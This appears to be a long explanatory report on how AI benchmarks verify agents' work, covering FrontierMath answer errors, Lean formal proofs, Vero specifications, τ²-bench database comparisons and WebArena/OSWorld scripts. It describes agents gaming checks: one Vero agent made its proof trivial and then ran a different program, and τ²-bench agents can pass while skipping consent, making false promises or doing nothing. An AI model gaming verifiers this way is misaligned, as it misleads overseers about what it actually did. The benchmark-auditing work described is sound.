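High scores would also offer some protection against wrong reference answers. If 10% of the reference answers were wrong, models could score 97% only by repeating most of the mistakes. HLE scores of 40% or 50% offer no such protection, because the questions with wrong reference answers could all be among those the models failed.

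Easy and hard exams measure different things, so a high score on simple questions is no evidence that a model can do advanced physics.

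## Mathematics: numeric answers and machine-checked proofs

Even a very hard mathematics question can have an answer that anyone could in principle confirm, because the answer follows from the question by logic, not from an experiment or a specialist's experience. Some benchmarks compare only the agent's final answer with a reference answer. Others require a complete proof in a language that a computer can check, so every step of the reasoning is checked, but someone has to translate the problem into that language first.

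### Matching a final answer

A verifier for decimal answers has to allow for rounding. It accepts an answer *x* if it is within some tolerance *ε* of the reference answer *r*:

|*x* − *r*| ≤ *ε*

Suppose the right answer is √2, which is about 1.414214. With a tolerance of 0.01, the verifier also accepts 17/12, a wrong answer that an agent might reach by a mistaken method. With a tolerance of 0.000001, it rejects 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places.

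Asking for exact answers avoids rounding, but the same number can be written in many ways. For example, 1/(√2 − 1) equals 1 + √2. A verifier can use algebra software to subtract the agent's expression from the reference answer and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. If the software can't simplify a complicated expression, the verifier may reject a correct answer.

Some answers are easy to guess, and a lucky guess raises a score just as a false acceptance does. An agent that solves 40% of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%. Large whole numbers are much harder to guess blindly, but an agent can work out a few small cases and guess the answer from the pattern.

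An agent can get the right answer for the wrong reason by following a pattern. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. An agent that assumes the number always doubles will be right about five points, but for six it will answer 32 when the correct answer is 31.

If a task asks only for the number, the agent that used the wrong rule has still completed the five-point task, and the verifier should pass it. But the pass is poor evidence that the agent can prove anything. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* makes a similar argument about contests with whole-number answers, which usually require quite different skills from contests that ask for proofs.

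### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, grades very hard problems by their final answers. Many would take a specialist hours, and the hardest could take days. Its most difficult part, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics. The agent can run Python code while it works, then submits a short program that must produce the answer within 30 seconds. The answer is often a whole number or an exact formula.

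Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but many appear to have fatal errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. Later, in May 2026, an update to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review.

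The corrected version came out a month later. It addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The first and last rows below are derived from the published corrections and removals.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| Share of version 1 corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

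The earlier 2% figure counted only errors that someone had already noticed, so it was a minimum. Even the cautious 10% was less than a quarter of the final figure.

The question can be faulty as well as the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch found one fault of each kind in Tier 4 in January 2026. For the problem with the faulty grader, Epoch regraded saved answers and found that five OpenAI model configurations had solved it. The other problem had a faulty statement, so regrading its saved answers would not have been enough. Epoch corrected the statement and reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two of them solved the problem.

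The June corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The increase is expected, because a wrong reference answer nearly always lowers a capable agent's score when that answer is a long number or an unusual formula. The agent is very unlikely to match such an answer by chance.

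For the same reason, high scores on the revised Tier 4 are evidence that most of its reference answers are now right. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) lists a score of 88% for Claude Fable 5. Two of the 43 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so 88% is 36 of the 41 private problems.

A model could also match a wrong answer because it had seen that answer before. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, but Claude Fable 5 was made by Anthropic, a competitor that lacks that access. The review for errors also relied on AI, so it could have missed mistakes that models share with the problem writers.

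### What a proof checker establishes

A benchmark that asks for proofs doesn't need a reference answer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that software has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular system for this among mathematicians. Its users write the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. They can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 proved theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

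When a benchmark requires a machine-checked proof, an agent can't pass by guessing, and noticing a pattern in small cases isn't enough unless it can prove that the pattern continues. But the proof checker's kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel can't confirm that this statement matches the original problem.

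One problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of counting and arrangement problems, had a formal statement that was trivially true because its assumptions could not be met. The problem is about an endless string of the letters *a* and *b* that repeats every *N* letters, where *N* is the shortest distance at which it repeats. To express "shortest", the Lean version required that the string not repeat at any distance smaller than *N*. Those distances included zero, and every string matches itself when shifted by zero letters, so no string could meet the requirement.

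In logic, any claim about all the members of an empty collection is true, so an agent could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. CombiBench later corrected the statement.

Allowing zero can also make the formal version of a true theorem false. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short formal version that looks right but allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false and no agent can prove it. Lean's arithmetic can surprise people who translate problems in other ways too, because dividing by zero gives zero, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, which can't be negative.

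Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how such faults affect scores. They tested two AI provers on 20 problems whose formal statements were provably faulty. Neither solved any, because the statements were impossible to prove. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three problems and the other solved two.

Statements that are too weak have the opposite effect and raise success rates. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found translation mistakes in the published Lean 4 versions of 118 of ProofNet's 371 undergraduate problems (31.8%). When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on the repaired statements instead of the weakened ones, success rates fell. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are sound.

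The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean could make it report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs counted as successes for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

### Testing the formal statement

AI provers can help find bad translations. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, collects 7,559 formal statements, including 1,642 open research problems. The maintainers regularly have AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements. A surprisingly easy proof of an open problem often means the translation left something out, and people who inspect the results mainly find mistranslations.

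The collection also includes 2,144 small test statements, which are simple facts that should be provable if a new definition is right. A failed test therefore points to a mistake in the definition. Contributors have corrected 291 mistranslations so far. For a newer, Lean-checked benchmark of 68 problems, Epoch AI took 50 from this collection and had AI translate the other 18. Epoch AI warns in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* that errors may remain.

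A formal statement can be correct without expressing the claim someone wants to support. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's checks could easily assume it did.

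### Letting agents prove that a task is faulty

Formal proofs can also replace tests for verifying software, and a proof can cover every possible input. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark of this kind by translating 43 real software projects into Lean. The benchmark has 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, which are formal statements of what the functions must do.

In one mode, the agent writes the functions and proves that they meet every specification. In the other, it receives a reference program and writes only the proofs. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves all its specifications, so one faulty specification can make the whole project impossible to solve.

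Vero therefore lets an agent submit a proof that the task itself is wrong. Lean checks the proof, and a person then reviews the task. Write *S*(*P*) for "program *P* meets specification *S*". The agent can prove any of three things:

- The reference program *R* fails at least one specification, so *S*(*R*) is false for some *S*.
- No program can meet a particular specification, so there is no *P* for which *S*(*P*) is true.
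- Several specifications contradict each other. A program can meet each one separately, but no program meets them all.

This works because each specification applies to any program, not just the reference program. An agent can therefore reason about all possible programs.

One contradiction was in a project that reads Base64, a way of writing data as text that uses the equals sign as filler at the end of a message. One specification required the program to recognise the equals sign as filler, but another required it to reject all characters with codes between those of "9" and "A", which include the equals sign. Human reviewers had missed the mistake. GPT-5.5 proved the contradiction in one line, and Ye and colleagues then excluded the equals sign from the rejected characters.

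Three specifications in another project were impossible to meet because they covered sorting by any comparison rule, including nonsensical ones, such as a rule that gives the same result for every pair of items. One specification was that a strictly ordered list has no duplicates, which is true only if the comparison rule makes sense. The repaired version requires a sensible rule.

During the benchmark's development, the agents' proofs revealed 38 confirmed faults in specifications across 9 of the 43 projects, and six groups of contradictory specifications. Most of the 38 faults were mistranslations (18) or missing conditions (17). The 38 faults affected only 1.4% of the specifications but 21% of the projects. If they had remained, an agent working with the reference programs could have solved at most 34 of the 43 projects (79%). Ye and colleagues repaired all of them before measuring any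 scores.

Repairs can introduce new errors. The first attempt to fix four specifications about counting bits was wrong, and the second of the two AI auditors caught the mistake. The researchers then proved that the reference program met each of seven repaired specifications, including these four.

The overlap between the two auditors gives a rough idea of how many faults both missed. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 faults and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If they had searched independently, the estimated total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which is about two more than they found. The true total is probably higher, because both are likely to miss the same difficult cases.

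This method also cannot find a specification that is too weak, because asking for too little creates no contradiction. In one project, a program has to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses an efficient method, but three agents wrote programs that try every possible assignment. These programs would be unusable with 20 workers and 20 jobs, which can be matched in more than 2 quintillion ways. The proofs are still valid, and Ye and colleagues accept the programs as correct because no specification mentions speed.

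An agent can also write a proof that doesn't apply to the program that runs. In a project on finding the shortest route through a network, one agent defined its function as whatever answer the specification called for, which made the proof trivial. It then had the computer run an ordinary route-finding program instead. That program's output matched the reference on 20,440 test networks, but the proof did not cover that program. Vero's grader now rejects this arrangement.

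### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of it in 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much code in a day, but the formal statement fits in a few lines and was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so the proof's author could not choose a convenient wording.

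Volunteers checked the statement and the proof separately. They copied Mathlib's statement into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Others ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof by that evening. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

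Using several checkers protects against a mistake in any one of them. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that allowed malicious code to get a false theorem past the kernel (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how such bugs led to the development of a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. That checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

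Checking the statement is much harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. If one of those definitions is wrong, the proof could be valid but prove a slightly different theorem.

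## τ²-bench: comparing databases after a customer service conversation

τ-bench, which the customer service AI company Sierra released in 2024, compares two databases to grade agents that talk to customers. Its successor, τ²-bench, followed in 2025. Comparing databases is as exact as checking a proof, but it covers only what the databases record.

The agent plays a representative of a shop or an airline. It receives a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. A second language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions about who it is, what it wants and what it would settle for. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.

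The verifier then compares the agent's final database with the one that the reference actions produce. On some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required text, such as a price. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, write the result as a product:

*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>

The first factor is 1 if the two databases are identical, and the second is 1 if all the required text appears. Otherwise each factor is 0, so an attempt must satisfy both checks to pass.

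Comparing databases works only if a task has a single correct outcome. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, for example, two good runs could charge different cards and leave different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each customer's preferences in enough detail to allow only one result. They ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4-turbo and checked the instructions for tasks the model rarely or never solved.

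### Wrong runs that leave the right database

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The reference solution makes one change, returning the bottle and refunding her credit card. The agent's messages must contain "54.04", the price of the bottle, and "41.64", evidently the saving from the exchange.

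The database shows whether the agent requested the right return and refunded the right card, but it holds no record of the conversation. The policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. An agent that returns the bottle without asking leaves the same database as one that asks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this case and caution that a full score may not be enough to show that the agent succeeded.

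The same reasoning gives the verdict on other wrong runs, assuming that both amounts appear somewhere in the agent's messages:

| What the agent does | Final database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle without asking for consent | Correct | Pass |
| Returns the bottle and falsely promises to exchange the chair next week | Correct | Pass |
| Returns the bottle, then mixes up the two savings | Correct | Pass |
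| Refunds the wrong card | Wrong | Fail |
| Says it has returned the bottle but has not | Wrong | Fail |

The last row shows the main strength of a database comparison: an agent can't pass just by claiming to have done the work. The first three rows show its weakness, since an agent can break the rules on consent and honesty without losing credit.

An agent that has never read the consent rule can ignore it and still pass. This may partly explain why GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% when Yao and colleagues withheld the policy. They suggest that the shop's rules are also close to common sense.

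Benchmark designers can make the database record more of the conversation. In the banking tasks, which were added later, the agent has to log that it has verified a customer's identity. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run of one such task and removed only the logging call and its result. Although the customer still gave her date of birth and address, the verifier rejected the run because the log entry was missing. However, a log entry shows only that the agent recorded a check, not that it did the check properly.

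### Credit for doing nothing

Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it doesn't qualify and refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the initial one, so an agent that does nothing passes if the task has no required text.

Zhu and colleagues tested this agent on the first version of the benchmark, along with one that outputs all the data. The second agent also passes a few tasks because the data contains the text they require. The table compares both agents with GPT-4o, the best model in Yao and colleagues' original tests.

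| Agent | Airline tasks | Shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| Does nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o scored lower than an agent that never replied. Measuring consistency makes the comparison worse. Yao and colleagues report a metric called pass^*k*, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent passes *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

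C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 5 passes in 10 runs, for example, the estimate for two attempts is 10/45, or 22%. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell from about 61% for one attempt to less than 25% for eight. The agent that does nothing behaves identically every time, so its airline score stays at 38% for any *k*.

Failing a task that requires no database change is good evidence that the agent broke a rule, but passing one could mean that it either refused correctly or did nothing. GPT-4o scored below 38%, so it must have failed some of the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, most likely by making a change it should have refused. When Yao and colleagues withheld the airline policy, the model's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, which suggests that an agent unaware of the rules often grants forbidden requests.

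One remedy is to combine a forbidden request with a permitted one. In one airline task, a customer, Mia Kim, wants to remove a passenger from a reservation, which the policy doesn't allow, and to book a cheap round trip to the West Coast. The agent must leave the existing reservation unchanged and make the new booking, so an agent that does nothing fails the task.

### Testing 146 tasks with altered reference actions

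Zhang and colleagues tested how well the verifier distinguishes right from wrong attempts on 146 airline and banking tasks. Each reference solution is a list of tool calls, so they could construct the test attempts mechanically. They tested the reference solution, a no-op, near-misses made by dropping one call or changing one argument to a neighbouring value, and valid alternatives made by adding a harmless call.

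They ran every attempt in a fresh environment. They also deleted individual checks from the verifier to confirm that at least one attempt would then get the wrong verdict. If none did, the attempts were not testing that check.

| Result | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt gets the right verdict | 89 | 61% |
| The no-op fails, but at least one near-miss passes | 33 | 23% |
| The no-op passes the database comparison | 24 | 16% |

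On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the verifier caught an average of 53% of the near-misses. This rate applies to the prepared attempts, not to real agents' mistakes. A near-miss can pass if the missing step, such as transferring a customer to a human colleague, does not change the database.

The 24 tasks in the last row are all airline tasks whose reference solutions change nothing in the database. One has required text, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks on the other 23. If the airline set still has its original 50 tasks, that agent would score 46%, more than the 38% that Zhu and colleagues found in the first version.

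The benchmark can already check whether the agent made particular calls, and it can use a model judge to check plain-language statements about the conversation. But expected calls don't count towards the score in the 24 tasks, and the judge's verdict doesn't count in any of the 146 tasks. Requiring the agent to look up the ticket would fail a silent agent, but it could also fail one that found the same information another way. A model judge could recognise a proper refusal, but it would make errors of its own. It would be simpler to report a separate score for tasks that require no change, so that readers could see how much of the total might come from doing nothing.

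The verifier accepted every valid alternative, so there is no sign that it penalises harmless extra steps. But these alternatives reached the same final database as the reference solution, so they can't show whether a task has a second acceptable outcome.

An agent can also fail because the simulated customer makes a mistake, such as asking for something that contradicts its instructions. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had people review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. In 13% of airline conversations and 12% of shop conversations, the customer made an error that prevented the agent from completing the task. The verifier is correct that the database is wrong in these conversations, but the agent didn't cause the failure. At that rate, even a perfect agent would fail about one airline conversation in eight.

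### Why the telecom tasks look sounder

τ²-bench added a set of telecom tasks in which the agent helps a customer fix a phone. The customer model can operate a simulated phone, using 15 tools that read its state and 15 that change it. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 audit 114 of these tasks. It found no major defects and only five tasks with minor ones.

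A likely reason is that a program assembles the telecom tasks from parts that it can test. Each part has functions that create a problem, functions that fix it and assertions that check the result. In one task, the program turns on the phone's airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card. The customer has to turn off airplane mode and reseat the card, and the assertion checks that the phone has service.

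Before accepting a task, the program applies the fixes and confirms that every assertion holds. It also confirms that the problem remains until all the fixes are in place. This rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing or by making only some of the fixes. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 combinations this way and selected 114 for the benchmark.

The telecom verifier uses only the assertions and does not compare the whole database with a reference. An agent can therefore repair the phone in any way, and the task doesn't need a single correct final database. But the verifier can miss unwanted changes that a full database comparison would catch. For example, one customer is willing to pay for two extra gigabytes of data but doesn't want a different mobile plan. If the agent changes the plan anyway and the internet becomes fast, the agent passes unless an assertion also covers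 the plan.

The simulated phone also makes the customer more reliable, because the customer can read the status bar instead of inventing an answer and is limited to the available tools. Barres and colleagues found that the customer made errors that prevented success in 3 of 50 telecom conversations (6%), about half the rate in the other two sets.

The clean audit is weaker evidence than tests like Zhang and colleagues' would be, because Claude read only the task definitions and observed no runs. Zhang and colleagues ran their attempts on the airline and banking tasks but not on telecom. The design of the telecom tasks gives good reason to expect fewer faults, but running nearly correct attempts with wrong arguments or unwanted side effects would be a more direct test.

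When the benchmark came out, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 56% of the airline tasks and 74% of the shop tasks. Part of the difficulty of the telecom tasks was guiding the customer, since GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher when it could operate the phone itself. Credit for doing nothing may also have raised the airline score.

### Repairs and successors

For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues also revised the original shop and airline tasks. They separated what each customer knows from what the customer doesn't know, then reviewed simulated conversations to find vague instructions and tasks with more than one solution. These revisions mainly prevent unfair failures. An agent could still pass a task that requires no database change by doing nothing.

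In March 2026, Sierra released version 1.0.0 under the title "Voice, knowledge, task quality". Zhang and colleagues cite this release for the tasks they audited, so it appears to still contain the 24 airline tasks on which an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison.

Other benchmarks have extended this approach. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses a simulated customer, working tools and fixed data, and its tasks can span several services. For example, an agent may have to search for, book and then change a reservation. The fixed data makes runs easier to reproduce.

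*MM-tau-p²* (2026) adds spoken conversations and customers with different personalities. It saves the transcript the agent receives from the speech recogniser, which can help reviewers tell a misheard order number from the agent's own mistake. Customers can also introduce new constraints partway through a conversation. A database comparison would then need a reference that accounts for them, or it could fail an agent for doing what the customer asked.

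## WebArena and OSWorld: scripted checks on websites and desktops

An agent on τ-bench can change records only through a short list of tools. Agents on WebArena and OSWorld click and type in ordinary websites and desktop programs, so they can reach the same goal in many more ways. These two benchmarks use a separate script for each task to decide whether the result counts as a success.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a map and the code-hosting site GitLab. Researchers run these copies on their own machines, so an agent can place orders or delete posts without affecting anyone. In each of the benchmark's 812 tasks, the agent must find information, open a particular page or change something on a site.

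Depending on the task, the script checks one or more of these:

- The agent's answer. Some tasks require text identical to the reference answer, others require certain words to appear, and others let GPT-4 decide whether the meaning matches.
- The address of the page where the agent stopped.
- The content of a page. The script picks out one element, such as the title of a new post, and compares its text with the expected text.
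- The site's stored data, which the script reads through a database query or the site's programming interface.

OSWorld gives the agent a virtual desktop with programs such as the LibreOffice office suite, the GIMP image editor and the Chrome browser. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. When the agent stops, a script fetches a file, a setting or other machine state and compares it with what the task's author expected. The script doesn't check the steps in between, as Epoch AI notes. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent is supposed to say so. An agent that called every task impossible would score about 8%.

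The same correct result can take several forms. Two agents might report the same amount of money as "$1,200" and "1200 dollars". Two URLs can lead to the same page even though one also includes the sort order. In a spreadsheet, an agent can make a heading bold by formatting one cell or the whole row. A script that checks for only one form rejects the others. Checks on page content also depend on the page's structure, so a correct attempt fails if an update renames the element that the script looks for.

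### Rechecking 150 recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often a recorded failure is wrong, using 150 public runs from five benchmarks that had each scored zero. The 57 OSWorld runs came from three sets of published results. The other 93 came from the web runs that Lù and colleagues had collected, and covered WebArena; VisualWebArena, its image-based relative; AssistantBench, which uses the open web; and WorkArena, which consists of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow.

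GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet separately read each run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, and labelled it a genuine failure, a false rejection, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. When the two groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote decided the label when they disagreed. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

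Of the 150 runs recorded as failures, 23 were recorded wrongly (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had completed the task in 16 of these runs, and the task was broken in the other 7.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
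| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

In one WebArena task, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the script rejected the answer. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage, which no agent could find because the virtual machine's folder for power information was empty.

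The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. By the same statistical method, the true share of failure verdicts that are wrong could be from about 10% to 42% on WebArena and from 10% to 29% on OSWorld. The estimate also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the two human groups judged 20.2% and 13.5% of the failure verdicts to be wrong, compared with 13.5% for GPT-5.5 and 7.7% for Claude. These runs were harder to judge than average because they included every disagreement between the models.

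Lù and colleagues' expert labels give some support to the WebArena figure. The gap between the experts' and the scripts' scores means at least 22% of GPT-4o's recorded failures were false rejections. For Qwen2.5-VL, the minimum is 5%, so the rate can differ a lot between agents.

Dong and colleagues did not check any passes, so their audit can't show whether the benchmarks understate or overstate success overall. There is also no fixed correction to add to a score, because the share of failures that are false rejections tends to rise as agents improve. If that share is 10.7%, as in the full sample, an agent with a score of 40% loses 6.4 points to false rejections.

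The audit also sorted the 122 genuine failures by cause. In 39%, the agent didn't check or didn't respond to the result of its actions. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. In another 35%, the agent planned badly or ignored part of the instruction. Only 14% came from errors in carrying out a reasonable plan, such as clicking the wrong button. The two models agreed less often about these causes than about whether the agent had failed, so the percentages are approximate.

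### Why WorkArena's checks did better

WorkArena's scripts read specific fields in records on the ServiceNow platform. If the task is to create a record with given values, each field usually has one correct value, and it doesn't matter which buttons the agent clicked or how it described its work. By contrast, all five false rejections on WebArena came from matching the text of the agent's answer.

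OSWorld's scripts also read the final state and still rejected eight correct attempts, so reading the final state does not by itself prevent this error. A document or a desktop setting can be right in many more forms than a field that holds a date or a person's name. This would explain the difference, although Dong and colleagues did not test it directly.

WorkArena's perfect result may also be partly due to weak agents. If they rarely completed these tasks, there were few correct attempts for the scripts to wrongly reject. Even without this problem, finding no errors in 24 failures is compatible with a true error rate as high as 14%. The audit also left out passes, so it could not be used to detect whether an agent had changed the right record but damaged another one.

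### A human review of WebArena-Lite

WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 WebArena tasks that is cheaper to test on than the full benchmark. *WebATLAS* (2025), a paper on a web agent, describes it as a quality-controlled subset and argues that many of the original tasks can't be done, since people completed only 78% of them. Some of those failures may have been human mistakes, so more than 78% of the tasks may be possible.

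*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) reports a human review of GPT-5.5's failures across all 165 tasks. The model attempted each task in four set-ups, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions. It kept a structured memory of its progress in all four set-ups and also received a written guide to the procedure in two. The reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the site's records, the screenshots or other evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements. A claim in the agent's own notes did not count.

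| Set-up | Action limit | Tasks passed by the script | Tasks passed after review | Score after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 | 58 | 35.2% |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 49 | 61 | 37.0% |
| Memory | 25 | 43 | 57 | 34.5% |
| Memory and guide | 25 | 51 | 63 | 38.2% |

The review found that 47 of the 468 recorded failures, about 10%, were actually successes. Correcting them raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The error rate is less than half that in Dong and colleagues' WebArena sample, but that sample is small enough to be consistent with a rate of 10%. Some correct answers had failed because of their format. In other runs, the script did not detect a successful change to the site, or the agent finished the task and then stopped or answered in a way that the script did not accept.

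These errors also distorted comparisons between set-ups. For the agent with memory alone, the script's count of successful tasks fell from 49 to 43 when the limit rose from 15 to 25 actions. After the review, the difference was one task. Someone who relied on the script could have concluded that allowing the agent more actions made it worse. The guide's advantage after the review was three tasks at the lower limit and six at the higher one, which is small enough to be luck.

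Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. If the scripts also passed some incomplete attempts, the true success rates are lower than those in the table.

### Fixed checks in WebArena Verified

El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) repaired the original benchmark in *WebArena Verified*. They reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty checks. They also removed the two loosest kinds of check, which were searching for words within an answer and asking a language model whether the answer was right.

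The agent now has to submit its answer in a fixed format. It states whether it retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page, and whether it succeeded. If it failed, it gives a specific reason, such as not finding the item or lacking permission. Any information it retrieved goes in a separate field, so the verifier doesn't have to find it in a paragraph of text.

The verifier then converts the submitted values to a standard form before comparing them. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the software's guide, describes a task in which an agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent can write "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the verifier converts them to full month names in lower case. Similar rules cover dates, currencies, map coordinates and web addresses. The same answer always gets the same verdict, which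 isn't guaranteed when a model judges the answers.

The new format can also prevent false acceptances. On some tasks that asked for information, the original script checked only whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent could pass without reporting the information. WebArena Verified fails such an attempt because the agent has to state that it retrieved data.

El Hattami and colleagues report that the changes reduced false rejections by about 11% on the one agent they tested. The benefit depends on how each agent words its answers, so more agents would need to be tested to show how much the repairs help in general. The paper also introduced a harder subset of 137 tasks, which costs 83% less to run than the full evaluation. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the subset has 258 tasks in the later software release, so "Hard" scores are comparable only within the same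 version.

The review did not remove every problem. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *WEB$HELL*, left out 23 of the 812 tasks because they could not download the copy of Wikipedia those tasks require. Hosting websites locally protects a benchmark from changes to the live web, but someone still has to keep the copies available.

### When a check requires a browser

For tasks that involve opening a page or changing a site, WebArena Verified also inspects a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains that the verifier checks each request's address, the page it came from and the site's response code. If the task is to open a user's to-do list on GitLab, for example, the verifier looks for a successful visit to the list's address.

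This has practical advantages over reading the page. The check still works after a page redesign, as long as the site's requests stay the same. Researchers can also save the recording and regrade the run later without starting up the websites.

But a check for a particular request can fail an agent that completes the task another way. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, ran into this problem with Baya, an agent that writes a complete program before it sees any content from the live site. The program works mainly through the sites' programming interfaces, so Baya can create the forum post that a task asks for without submitting the browser form that the verifier checks for. The attempt would then fail even though the post exists.

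Chow and colleagues therefore kept WebArena Verified's revised instructions but went back to checking the answer or the final state of the site. Where the original task was to reach a certain page, they asked for information found only on that page. Browser agents could pass by meeting either these checks or the network check. On 581 tasks, Baya scored 77.8%, a browser-only agent scored 55.1%, and an agent that could use both the browser and the programming interfaces scored 66.7%.

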